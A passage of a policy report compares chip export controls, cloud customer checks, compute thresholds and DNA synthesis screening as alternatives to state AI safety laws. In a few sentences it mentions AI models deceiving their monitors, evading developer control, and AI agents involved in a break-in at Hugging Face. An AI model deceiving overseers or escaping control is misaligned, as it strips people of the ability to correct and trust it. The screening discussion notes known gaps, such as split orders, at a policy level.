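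### Export licenses

Since October 2022, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has required a license to export advanced chips to China if their performance exceeds set limits. In November 2023, BIS extended the requirement to buyers headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo, wherever the chips were going, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*. Without this change, a Chinese company could have avoided the requirement by taking delivery in another country, such as Malaysia. In guidance issued on 31 May 2026, BIS told exporters that they still needed these licenses, including for foreign subsidiaries of Chinese parent companies (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026).

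How much protection this gives depends on how officials decide license applications, and their policy has changed repeatedly. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a much broader licensing rule, the AI Diffusion Rule (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*). In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule's new requirements (Greenberg Traurig, *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*). In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* relaxed the treatment of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips. Officials had previously refused applications to sell these chips to China by default, and they now consider each application on its merits.

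For years Chinese companies could also rent chips that they could not buy. Renting computing time from a foreign data center does not move a chip across a border, and BIS had no clear authority over it, according to *AI Export Controls*, a paper from the American Action Forum, a center-right policy institute. The interim final rule that BIS announced on 16 November 2026 is meant to close this gap by restricting chip sales to the data centers. CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) reports that exporters now need licenses to sell advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Commerce Department sees a high risk of diversion. Data centers, chip exporters and foreign chip factories must also investigate who owns or controls their customers.

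The rule took effect on 19 November, according to *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (EconoTimes, 2026). Congress may soon go further. *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (The Business Times, 2026) reported on 9 December that lawmakers were speeding up a package of export-control bills that had been in preparation for months.

### Customer checks, cluster reports and location checks

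Few companies own enough chips to train a frontier model, so a newcomer would probably rent them from a cloud provider. It therefore makes sense to apply a know-your-customer rule to cloud providers. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, cites a proposal by Egan and Heim that borrows the idea from banking law, which requires banks to identify their customers to prevent money laundering.

The California Legislature's *SB 1047* would have required the operator of a large computing cluster to ask about a customer's plans, record contact details and means of payment, log the internet addresses from which the customer used the cluster, keep these records for seven years, and be able to shut down the customer's models promptly.

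The Commerce Department proposed a federal version in January 2024. It would have made US cloud providers and their foreign resellers verify the identity of foreign customers and report any who trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks. Unlike SB 1047, it did not cover American customers. President Trump revoked the executive order behind the reporting duty in January 2025, before the department had issued a final rule.

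The same order, which President Biden signed in 2023, required companies to tell the government about large computing clusters, including their location and total computing power. This requirement covered clusters whose machines shared a fast network and could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second. SB 1047 used the same figure. A cluster of that size running at 40 percent of its capacity would complete 10^26 operations in 29 days.

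Location checks are meant to detect chips that leave the country where the buyer said they would be. In one method, a trusted server sends a coded challenge to the chip and times the reply. If the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within 1,500 kilometers of the server, because even at the speed of light a signal could not travel farther and back in that time. Several servers in different places can narrow down the chip's location.

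The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in May 2025, would require location checks for advanced chips. In November, it was one of three chip-security bills that senators were considering for the annual defense bill, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). The Semiconductor Industry Association had called its requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately said the company could meet them.

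Nvidia has since begun to require checks itself. IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) reports that companies outside the United States that specialize in renting out AI chips ("neoclouds") will have to use Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software to verify their chips' identity and location for BIS audits. A chip can pass these checks while a forbidden customer uses it from another country, so they work best alongside checks on customers.

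| Control | Who would have to act | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Export licenses | Chip sellers and foreign data centers | In force, and stricter since November |
| Checks on cloud customers | Cloud providers | Part of the November rule for overseas data centers; SB 1047 vetoed; federal proposal of 2024 not final |
| Reports on large clusters | Cluster owners | Federal duty revoked in January 2025 |
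| Location checks | Chipmakers and data centers | Bill before Congress; Nvidia requires them of some foreign customers |

### The harms these controls reach

Export controls apply to foreign buyers. They do not cover a person in Ohio who asks a lawfully trained American model for help with a weapon, or an American developer whose model deceives the people monitoring it. Legislators in California, New York and Illinois wrote their laws to address these cases.

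The best argument that export controls protect a state's residents is that they may delay powerful open models with weak safeguards. If a Chinese company publishes such a model, anyone in Ohio can download it, and no state law can make the company withdraw it. Delaying the model also delays the help it could give to criminals everywhere. Once the model is public, however, the controls can at most limit how many copies people run.

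Checks on cloud customers could expose a criminal group that rented thousands of chips to train its own model, but few criminals would need to train one. Someone who wants help with a pathogen can use an existing model, and removing the safeguards from an open model takes a tiny fraction of the computing used to train it. Ansari points out that checks get harder when customers run models instead of training them. A customer who trains a frontier model is large and stays for months, whereas requests to a finished model arrive in huge numbers, often from other programs. Ansari assessed 20 ways to govern the running of models and found that 15 rely on technology already in commercial use, but none worked adequately against a government that ran the model itself.

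SB 1047's customer rule came closest to addressing loss of control. If a model evaded its developer's control, a cloud provider with the power to shut it down could still do so. But the provider would first have to learn of the problem, and companies such as Google train models in their own data centers, where no outside provider could intervene. A customer check alone would not have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, because the agents belonged to OpenAI, one of the best-known AI companies.

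Chip controls also make stolen model weights less useful, because a thief needs chips to run a large model for many users. The controls do not address discrimination.

### Smuggled chips and models trained under the controls

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in May 2025 that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", and added that nobody could hide a two-tonne system in a backpack. On 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it". *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026), an essay republished by ChinaTechNews, quotes both statements and argues that Nvidia grew by selling to everyone without needing to know where its chips ended up.

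The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. Known cases suggest that much of the trade passes through companies that look legitimate. CyberScoop cites reports of $12 billion in chip deals between Nvidia and a company called Megaspeed, and says some of those chips may have gone to China. House Democrats are asking whether US officials mishandled a related investigation in Singapore, according to EconoTimes.

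Even if 140,000 chips were smuggled into China, the controls may still have limited its supply, because without the controls Chinese companies could have bought as many chips as Nvidia could supply, at the normal price and with technical support. China's own chips have not made up the difference in the largest data centers. Epoch AI estimates that a Huawei data center in Inner Mongolia has 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. This compares two sites rather than two countries, but it suggests that the controls make very large training runs harder in China.

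The controls have not stopped Chinese companies from building strong models. In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it had trained its V3 model on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips. A common estimate of training compute is six times the number of model weights used for each token (a word or part of a word), times the number of tokens in the training data. For V3 this gives 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3×10^24 operations, a thirtieth of the threshold in the state laws. A month later DeepSeek used V3 to build R1, an open model that performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 on several difficult tests.

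Supporters and critics of export controls both cite this case. Nvidia designed the H800 to stay just inside the 2022 limits, and could lawfully sell it to China until BIS tightened them in October 2023. V3 is therefore better evidence of what happens under a loose rule than under a strict one. But DeepSeek also used its chips carefully, and better methods can make up for a shortage of chips even under a strict rule.

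### Smaller training runs

Algorithms improve quickly, so developers need less computing each year to reach a given level of ability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines the results of many tests into a single scale of ability and estimates that efficiency rises about sixfold a year. At that rate, a result that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 1.7×10^25 in a year and about 2.8×10^24 in two years, which is slightly less than DeepSeek used for V3.

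The table converts those numbers into hardware, assuming an H100 can perform 10^15 operations per second and training uses 40 percent of a chip's capacity.

| When | Operations for the same result | H100 chips for a 90-day run | Time on a cluster of 10^20 operations per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 10^26 | 32,000 | 29 days |
| In one year | 1.7×10^25 | 5,400 | 5 days |
| In two years | 2.8×10^24 | 900 | 19 hours |

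If all 140,000 chips in the smuggling estimate were H100s, they could support four of these runs at once today and more than 150 in two years. Requiring owners to report large clusters would become less effective in the same way. Under the revoked federal rule, a cluster a tenth of the reportable size could complete the run in about eight days in 2028 without its owner having to report it.

The decline may be slower outside the leading companies, which keep many of their methods secret. A buyer of smuggled chips benefits from a better algorithm only after someone publishes, leaks or rediscovers it. The sixfold figure is also an estimate based on past progress, and the pace could change.

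Better algorithms also help the companies with the most chips, so export controls can preserve a country's lead even as they become less able to stop other countries from developing a particular ability. That may satisfy an official who wants to stay ahead of China. It is less useful to a state that wants to prevent a biological attack, because a model that can guide a novice through making a pathogen is just as dangerous when a better model exists elsewhere.

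Recent disclosures suggest that training frontier models takes less computing than outsiders believed. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. He added that public estimates of Anthropic's training compute had usually been too high. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a user of the forum LessWrong reported a clarification that the figure includes the later stages of training. The user called it "really bad news" for international agreements that would depend on monitoring large clusters. Another user replied that, because Kaplan said "most", Anthropic's biggest models, Mythos and Fable, may have taken more.

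Kaplan called computing "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, since companies need it for experiments as well as for the final training run. They also need it to serve customers and to run large teams of agents. A limit on chips can therefore restrict how widely someone uses a dangerous model, even after it no longer prevents them from training one.

### What this means for the states' thresholds

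The same trend undermines the 10^26 threshold in the state laws. Under SB 53, a frontier developer must publish a transparency report only when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. Its provisions on catastrophic risk and reportable incidents also apply only to frontier models. If Anthropic trained its most capable model with 9×10^25 operations, none of these duties would apply to that model. The state would also have to rely on the company's own count of operations, because outsiders' estimates are unreliable.

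The amount of computing used in training was a better guide to a model's ability when nearly all of it went into one stage. When European legislators drafted the EU's AI Act, 90 to 99 percent of training compute went into pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*. Developers now get large gains from later training that rewards a model for solving problems. For example, in Kaplan's data, cited in Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4.5 did better than its o3 model on the usual measure of pretraining but scored 137 on Anthropic's index of overall ability, compared with 149 for o3.

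Models such as o1, which do more computing on each question, weaken the measure further. In Ansari's example, an ability that takes 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in one pass takes perhaps only 10^24 in a model that tries many answers.

Lowering the threshold to 10^25 operations, the figure in the EU's act, would give the states only about 15 more months if efficiency kept rising sixfold a year. It would also cover many more models as chips get cheaper and companies spend more on training. Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* that 103 to 306 models would exceed 10^25 by the end of 2028. A fixed threshold can therefore cover a growing number of ordinary models while missing some of the most capable ones.

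*California SB 53* (2025) includes a legislative finding that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose catastrophic risks in future and require new legislation. The state's first review of its frontier model definition is due by 1 January 2027, as Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn note in *Beyond FLOPs*. They also describe a more flexible arrangement in the EU, where the European Commission can treat a dangerous model below the compute threshold as posing systemic risk, and a developer can argue that a model above it poses none. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) defended compute as an initial filter that regulators should update and combine with other measures.

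A state can repair its law fairly easily, because the duties to publish a framework and report incidents do not depend on how many chips a company used. Legislators could keep those duties and choose which companies they cover by revenue, research spending or capability test results. Kaplan proposes assessing what finished models can do, how well they can evade monitoring, and how much they contribute to building their successors. Hardware controls have no such substitute, because they work by detecting the size of a training run. A dangerous run that needs only 900 chips looks much like the ordinary work of a university or a drug company.

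### Who pays for hardware controls

Chipmakers bear the most visible cost of export controls. In April 2025 the government began to require licenses for the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and purchase commitments, and expected to lose about $8 billion in sales in the following quarter. That expected loss in sales was about 800 times a high estimate of what the three state laws cost a large developer each year, about $10 million.

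Licensing also causes delay. The State, Defense and Energy departments often review applications alongside BIS, and each can ask for more information. Under the November rule, companies with pending sales to the five added countries have 90 days to obtain licenses. Data center operators in those countries must wait for chips and investigate their customers, even if no customer is connected to China. American Action Forum warns that controls on remote access could also affect US universities, because federal law can treat sharing controlled technology with a foreign student as an export. A university might need a license before the student could use a cloud service.

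These costs fall on different people than the costs of the state laws do. A US developer pays almost nothing for export controls and may benefit if the controls leave more chips for American buyers. That helps explain why hardware controls can look cheap to AI companies and their investors.

Existing export controls also cannot make up for the repeal of a state law, because they are already in force and their costs and benefits would be the same whether or not California kept SB 53. Replacing SB 53's protection would require an additional control on American companies, and the relevant cost is the cost of that additional control.

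Customer checks at US cloud providers are the most plausible option. At $2 per chip-hour, renting 32,000 chips for 90 days costs about $139 million. A provider already knows a lot about anyone who spends that much, so recording a few more details would add little work. But the state would learn mainly the names of large AI companies, most of which it already knows, and nothing about what their models can do.

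A check strict enough to keep up with better algorithms would be more expensive and more intrusive. In two years it would have to cover customers who spend about $3.9 million to rent 900 chips for three months. These could include hospitals, biotechnology companies and university departments. Under a rule like SB 1047's, the provider would keep their payment details and a log of their access for seven years. Ansari explains that checks on people who only run models would raise greater privacy concerns, because the provider might have to monitor individual requests.

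Export controls are a heavier burden than a duty to publish a safety framework. Location checks may cost little, since Nvidia already has the software, but they don't show how an American company trains or tests its models. A customer check limited to the very largest buyers is the only hardware control on domestic developers that is about as light as disclosure, and it would give the public much less information than the frameworks and incident reports it replaced.

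## Screening of synthetic DNA and other biological controls

Someone who wants to make a biological weapon needs a pathogen as well as instructions, and one way to get the pathogen is to buy made-to-order DNA. The companies that sell DNA can screen each order and refuse the dangerous ones. Screening has the widest support of all the alternatives to state training rules. The heads of the leading AI companies, several DNA manufacturers, Dean Ball and the sponsor of New York's RAISE Act all favor it, and California made it compulsory in September 2026. But screening covers only biological threats, and in tests, suppliers have missed orders they should have caught.

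Screening of synthetic DNA predates the worry about AI. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces it to 2002, when scientists made poliovirus by chemical synthesis. Private developers wrote the first screening software a few years later. In 2009 suppliers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium to develop voluntary safeguards.

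### How a supplier screens an order

A customer sends the supplier a sequence of letters, each standing for one nucleotide, the basic unit of DNA and RNA. The supplier checks the sequence and, if necessary, the customer before shipping the finished molecule, which can arrive within days of the order.

Software compares the order with databases of known genes to find any "sequence of concern". According to guidance from Rutgers, the federal government's 2024 screening framework defined this as a sequence whose best match belongs to a federally regulated pathogen or toxin. A sequence did not count if an unregulated organism also had it. Dangerous bacteria share many ordinary genes with harmless relatives, so without this exception suppliers would stop many legitimate orders.

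The software checks an order in overlapping stretches. Under the 2024 framework, each stretch was 200 nucleotides long, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. In an order of 1,000 nucleotides, the first stretch runs from position 1 to 200, the second from 2 to 201, and so on, which gives 801 comparisons. The framework was due to shorten the stretch to 50 nucleotides in October 2026, which would give 951. With shorter stretches, the software can detect smaller pieces of a dangerous gene, but each stretch is also more likely to resemble such a gene by chance, so the supplier may have more false alarms to review.

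A supplier can still fill an order after a match, because some customers, such as vaccine laboratories, have good reasons to buy a gene from a dangerous virus. The supplier therefore checks who the customer is, whether the customer's institution does this kind of research, and what the DNA is for. If the answers are unsatisfactory, the supplier should withhold the DNA and report the order to the authorities.

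A dangerous sequence is harder to detect when a buyer orders it in pieces that look harmless separately and joins them later. A supplier can compare a customer's orders over time, but it cannot see what the same customer bought elsewhere. Detecting orders split across suppliers requires them to share information, which they are reluctant to do without protection for their customers' trade secrets.

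Benchtop synthesizers let buyers print DNA in their own laboratories without going through a supplier. Checking who buys the machine helps, but the buyer may resell it or let others use it. The machine therefore has to screen each job itself or send it to someone who will.

### What federal and California law require

On 5 November 2026 the White House replaced the 2024 framework with a stricter policy, which comes fully into force in October 2027. Its main requirement is that anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research must buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop machines from approved suppliers, according to *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* by NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats.

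To be approved, a supplier must send every order of 50 or more nucleotides through a screener that the standards agency NIST has verified. The supplier must also verify its customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. A new benchtop machine must not run any job that a verified screener has not authorized, except for limited offline use under conditions that NIST has checked.

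The biggest change is that suppliers no longer attest to their own compliance. NIST will set the standards and test suppliers with realistic mock orders, and the Department of Health and Human Services will publish a list of approved suppliers, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. If even one researcher breaks the rules, the institution can lose its federal funding immediately and be ineligible for up to five years.

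The policy does not bind privately funded companies or individuals. A supplier with both publicly and privately funded customers may decide to screen everyone, but one with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening. A future administration could also revise the policy, and NIST's work depends on funding that Congress has not guaranteed. The Stanford bioengineer Drew Endy called the move to verified screening real progress but doubted that the money would arrive, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of a news story in *Science*.

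The U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), or S. 3741, would close the gap for private buyers. Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced it on 29 January. It would give the Commerce Department a year to write rules for everyone who sells synthetic DNA or synthesis machines to buyers in the United States, including foreign companies. The rules would require

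- checks of both sequences and customers;
- a shared system for detecting orders split among suppliers, designed to protect customers' privacy;
- audits and mock orders at random intervals, with a grace period for suppliers that fail;
- faster review for universities and other institutions with a good record.

The attorney general could sue violators for up to $500,000 if they are individuals and up to $750,000 if they are organizations. The department would have to review the rules at least every two years. The bill contains no clause preempting state law.

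S. 3741 had not passed by 12 November, when NTI urged Congress to combine it with a House bill, H.R. 10197. Representatives introduced that bill only on 31 August, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197* (2026). Unpassed bills expire when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce both. The House has passed a more modest bill, H.R. 3029, which would fund NIST's research on screening standards. It creates no new regulatory regime, as its manager told the House on 20 July (Congressional Record's *Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act* (2026)).

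California acted first, when Newsom signed Assembly Bill 1864 on 30 September 2026 after the Assembly approved the final text by 77 votes to 0. The law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1864* (2026), forbids suppliers from making synthetic DNA in California, or selling it to a customer there, unless they follow the 2024 federal framework and publicly attest that they do. The same rule applies to makers of benchtop machines. The law also turns what suppliers "should" do under the framework into requirements. The attorney general can seek up to $5,000 for each day of a violation, so after 150 days the maximum would exceed the $750,000 in S. 3741.

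The White House replaced the 2024 framework five weeks after Newsom signed the law, but California still requires the old version, and only the legislature can change that. The original bill would have let suppliers follow regulations from the state's health department instead, according to the California Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1864* (2026), but the final text omits this option. The final text also delays the framework's later provisions, including the 50-nucleotide check and the search for split orders, until 13 October 2027. The state's minimum stays at 200 nucleotides until then.

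Despite this, California's law reaches buyers that the federal policy leaves out.

| Buyer | Federal policy of November 2026 | California's AB 1864 | S. 3741, if enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federally funded laboratory in California | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Privately funded startup in California | No | Yes | Yes |
| Federally funded laboratory in Ohio | Yes | Only if the supplier makes the DNA in California | Yes |
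| Private individual in Ohio | No | Only if the supplier makes the DNA in California | Yes |
| Foreign buyer using a foreign supplier with no US customers | No | No | No |

New York may follow. A screening bill by Alex Bores, who also sponsored the RAISE Act, passed the Assembly on 23 March 2026 and went to the Senate's health committee, according to PRIA's *Relates to the operation of gene synthesis providers and manufacturers* (2026). Bores evidently sees screening as a complement to duties on AI developers, as does the Secure AI Project, which helped shape the Illinois act and cosponsored AB 1864.

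### The AI companies' letter

The chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter on 3 June 2026 asking legislators to make screening mandatory. Meta's chief AI officer and the heads of the DNA manufacturers Twist Bioscience and Ansa Biotechnologies also signed. The letter, in FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), calls screening "one of the best understood and least disruptive biosecurity measures available". It asks Congress to act in the current session and invites states to adopt rules based on existing federal and industry guidelines so that their laws don't conflict.

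The signatories also want suppliers to record every order, so that investigators can trace a threat that screening missed. These records would help with split orders, whose pieces may look suspicious only after someone has put them together. The federal policy specifies how long suppliers must keep such records, but S. 3741 does not.

The letter is good evidence that screening is practical, because companies that would have to do it signed. It is weaker evidence that screening could replace the state laws, since the signatories say they have "a wide range of views on how to approach AI policy" and do not ask for any law to be repealed. Ball, who thinks biology is easier to police in the laboratory supply chain than in software, signed the letter. So did Anthropic, which supported both AB 1864 and the Illinois law on AI developers.

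Self-interest also explains some of the support. Screening costs AI companies almost nothing, and a mandatory rule protects suppliers that already screen from cheaper competitors that don't. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, lists industry capture of the regulators among the risks. But self-interest does not make the policy wrong, and scientists with no commercial interest in screening signed the same letter.

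### Rules on pathogens and risky research

While screening applies to genetic material, the federal select agent rules cover a list of especially dangerous microbes and toxins, such as the Ebola virus and the bacterium that causes anthrax. A laboratory must register with the federal government before it possesses any of them. It must also keep them secure, let officials inspect its facilities, and get approval before transferring them to another laboratory. The FBI checks the background of each person who will have access.

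These rules, like screening, apply whether or not a person used an AI model. They also helped define the sequences that suppliers look for under the 2024 framework, so if a dangerous organism is missing from the list, both controls may miss it. The framework's later provisions, which California will apply from October 2027, partly correct this by adding sequences known to make an organism more harmful, even if they come from an unregulated organism.

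Federal research policy has moved in the same direction. On 28 July 2026 the White House restricted two categories of high-risk work, one of them dangerous gain-of-function research, which could make a pathogen more harmful or transmissible. *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) explains that earlier oversight depended on a limited list of pathogens, while the new policy is based on the possible consequences of an experiment. That should help with unlisted organisms, but it requires more judgment from the people who apply it.

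All these controls, like export controls on chips, would stay in force if California repealed SB 53. They could replace the law only if they became stronger, or if they are already so effective that safeguards on AI models add little.

### How well screening works

Tests suggest that screening still misses many dangerous orders. In 2024, researchers sent suppliers a disguised order, and most of them filled it. Screening was voluntary for most sales at the time, so the test measured what companies did, and good screening may work much better. A buyer would also still have had to turn the DNA into a working pathogen. Even so, the result makes it unsafe to assume that screening stops 90 percent of attempts, as the earlier example of layered defenses did.

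Screening software mostly looks for resemblance to known sequences, but AI design tools can propose proteins that look unfamiliar and might still behave like a known toxin. Researchers reported in Science in 2025 that screening software missed some of these designs. Developers then updated the software, which caught more of them, though not all. The researchers worked with computer predictions and did not make the proteins, so their results do not show how many of the missed designs would have been harmful.

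That repair shows an advantage of screening over safeguards on models. An update to widely used screening software protects every supplier that installs it, whereas nobody can update copies of an open AI model that people have already downloaded. But the researchers had to find the weakness before anyone could fix it. S. 3741 would have NIST develop models that predict what an unfamiliar sequence does, and NTI wants federal tests of screeners to include sequences designed by AI.

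Advocates have set targets that allow for some failure. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) calls for more than 80 percent of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030, and for 90 percent of suppliers to recognize dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If the second figure applied only to suppliers that screen, about 72 percent of all suppliers would meet both targets (0.8 × 0.9). The share of orders handled by those suppliers could be higher, because large companies fill more orders and are more likely to screen. The paper also calls for suppliers and officials to limit what they disclose so that an attacker can't tell which companies might let an order through.

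Imperfect screening is more useful when suppliers report refused orders to the FBI. A refused buyer can try another supplier, but after a report, each new attempt is another chance to get caught. Even a low detection rate may therefore deter someone who fears prison, though it would do less to stop someone who expects to die in the attack.

### How much AI helps a novice

How well any of these controls can substitute for rules on AI developers depends partly on how much AI helps attackers. If a model's advice makes little difference in the laboratory, safeguards on the model prevent few attacks.

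The best direct evidence comes from a randomized trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, found that help from AI models did not significantly affect whether the novices completed a core set of tasks. The trial is more informative about this question than a written test because it measured what people did, and knowing a procedure evidently does not make a beginner good at carrying it out. On one such test, OpenAI's o3 beat 94 percent of expert virologists at solving problems with laboratory procedures, according to a 2025 paper quoted in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Gene synthesis equipment manufacturers and providers* (2026).

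The trial does not show that AI help is harmless, however. With 153 people, only a large effect is easy to detect. Suppose that half of them had an AI model, and that 10 percent of the people without one finished the tasks, compared with 20 percent of the people with one. The difference would be 10 percentage points, with a standard error of about 5.7, which falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. A trial of this size could thus miss a doubling of the success rate. (These percentages are invented to show the arithmetic.)

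The models have also improved greatly since mid-2025. The signatories of the June letter called the evidence on present threats "genuinely mixed" but saw a real possibility that the knowledge barriers would erode. Three weeks later Ossoff (2026), a US senator, quoted that warning in a letter to the White House science office.

The trial weakens the case for requiring developers to put safeguards on models more than it weakens the case for screening. Safeguards prevent only the harm that a model's help would have added, while screening also stops skilled people who never needed a model. A legislator who doubts that AI helps novices much should therefore prefer screening, while one who expects that help to grow quickly has a stronger reason to want both.

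### Whether the choice of model matters

Advocates say that screening works no matter which AI model an attacker used, and this is largely true. Screening therefore deals better than the state laws do with foreign open models and with small specialized models below the compute threshold.

The claim fails if the model changes what the attacker orders. A design tool might propose a sequence unlike any on a screening list, and a capable assistant might help the buyer look legitimate. In those cases, safeguards on the model also protect the screening. Developers' reports on what their models can do would help the people who maintain the lists and write the tests.

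Other gaps have little to do with AI. Someone can obtain a pathogen from nature, for example from an infected animal or patient, without ordering any DNA. The select agent rules apply once a person has a listed organism, but officials may not know that the person has it. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins told Science that there are also many ways to modify DNA without synthesizing it from scratch, and worried that policy had focused on synthesis and left other routes open.

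Insiders can pass a customer check without lying, because they work for laboratories with legitimate reasons to handle dangerous material. The FBI concluded that a scientist at a US Army laboratory had sent the anthrax letters of 2001. Screening DNA orders would not have stopped someone who already worked with the bacterium, and an AI developer's safeguards would probably not have helped much either, since an expert needs less advice. Background checks, good laboratory records and colleagues who notice odd behavior are more relevant to the danger from insiders.

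S. 3741 would only partly close the gap in screening foreign suppliers. It would cover their sales to American buyers, but a US court may struggle to collect damages from a company with no property in the country. No US law requires screening of sales between foreign suppliers and foreign buyers, and a contagious disease released abroad could still reach California. Hopkins suggests that foreign suppliers might adopt American standards to keep their American customers, but suppliers with no American customers would not have that incentive. Hopkins also notes parallel efforts in Britain, the European Union and New Zealand.

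Benchtop synthesizers that laboratories already own present a similar problem. The new federal policy covers newly made machines and encourages manufacturers to buy back or exchange old ones, but Gronvall pointed out that it does not require them to do so. The gap should shrink as the old machines wear out.

For these reasons, even supporters treat screening as part of a larger defense. Gronvall wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness, which help against natural epidemics as well as attacks. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) covers screening in the same chapter as the risks of general-purpose AI models, and has other chapters on detecting outbreaks, tracing their source and responding to them. These measures also work regardless of the AI model used, and some work regardless of the pathogen. However, they limit the damage from an attack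 rather than prevent the attack, and they cost far more than checking orders.

### What screening costs and who pays

Screening has fixed costs, such as software, secure records and someone to run the system, and costs that rise with the number of flagged orders. Suppliers can use open-source software, so staff time is probably the larger expense for many. A small supplier spreads the fixed costs over fewer orders, as this example with invented figures shows.

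| | Small supplier | Large supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Orders per year | 2,000 | 500,000 |
| Fixed costs of $200,000 a year, per order | $100 | $0.40 |
| Reviewing 1 order in 100 at $100 each, per order | $1 | $1 |
| Total cost per order | $101 | $1.40 |

An extra $1.40 would matter little to most customers, but an extra $101 might drive the small supplier out of business. If that supplier could hire an outside screener for $20,000 a year instead, its cost would fall to $11 per order. Access to outside screening therefore matters more to small firms than the exact wording of the duty. Hopkins recommends expanding the outside screening industry, and the federal policy lets suppliers use outside screeners that NIST has verified.

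False alarms matter more to large suppliers. In the example, if the shorter 50-nucleotide check doubled the share of flagged orders to 2 in 100, the large supplier's yearly cost of reviewing them would rise from $500,000 to $1 million. Customers would also wait longer for harmless DNA. S. 3741 is meant to limit these costs and delays by exempting clearly harmless sequences from customer checks and giving established institutions a faster review.

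The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2026) said that many leading US biotechnology firms already follow the standards that S. 3741 would impose. For these firms, the bill would mainly add audits and paperwork, much as state AI laws add little to what the largest AI developers were already doing. Suppliers that have never screened orders would pay the full cost, but their compliance would also add the most safety.

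Universities would also have more to do. Kevin Esvelt, an MIT biologist who supports the federal policy, expects it to create a great deal of work for their biosafety officers, according to 王. The direct cost to the public looks modest by comparison. H.R. 3029 would authorize $5 million a year for NIST's research from 2027 to 2031, half of the $10 million given earlier as a high estimate of one large developer's yearly cost under the three state AI laws. NIST would need more than research money to test every supplier regularly.

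Screening burdens AI developers much less than the state AI laws do, but it compares less favorably on the burden to interstate commerce, which is what matters under the Pike test. SB 53 requires documents from a handful of companies, while AB 1864 sets conditions on each sale of synthetic DNA to a Californian and on DNA that a Californian company makes for buyers anywhere. The Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis nevertheless concluded that AB 1864 should not conflict with the dormant Commerce Clause, and the committee received no timely opposition to the bill.

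When Newsom vetoed an earlier screening bill in 2021, he asked whether a patchwork of state and federal rules was the best way to handle an international problem. Five years later he signed AB 1864, accepting for DNA the kind of state action that critics oppose for AI. Critics can reply that a DNA supplier can refuse an order from California without changing what it makes for customers in Texas. This distinguishes DNA screening from a rule on how to train a model, but not from a duty to publish a safety framework.

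## Controls on chemical, radiological and nuclear materials

A government can set rules for plutonium, radioactive cobalt and chlorine by amount and concentrate on the places that hold the most, because no one can grow more of these materials from a tiny sample, as someone might with a pathogen. How well this works depends on how many such places there are. In the United States, two commercial plants hold licenses for the largest amounts of bomb-usable nuclear material, about 960 organizations hold the more dangerous radioactive sources, and about 45,000 sites handled hazardous chemicals in 2023.

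### Nuclear material

A nuclear weapon needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Less than 1 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form a bomb requires, and raising that share to weapons grade takes a large industrial plant. Plutonium comes from reactors, and extracting it from used fuel takes a separate, specialized plant. Only governments have produced enough of either for a bomb.

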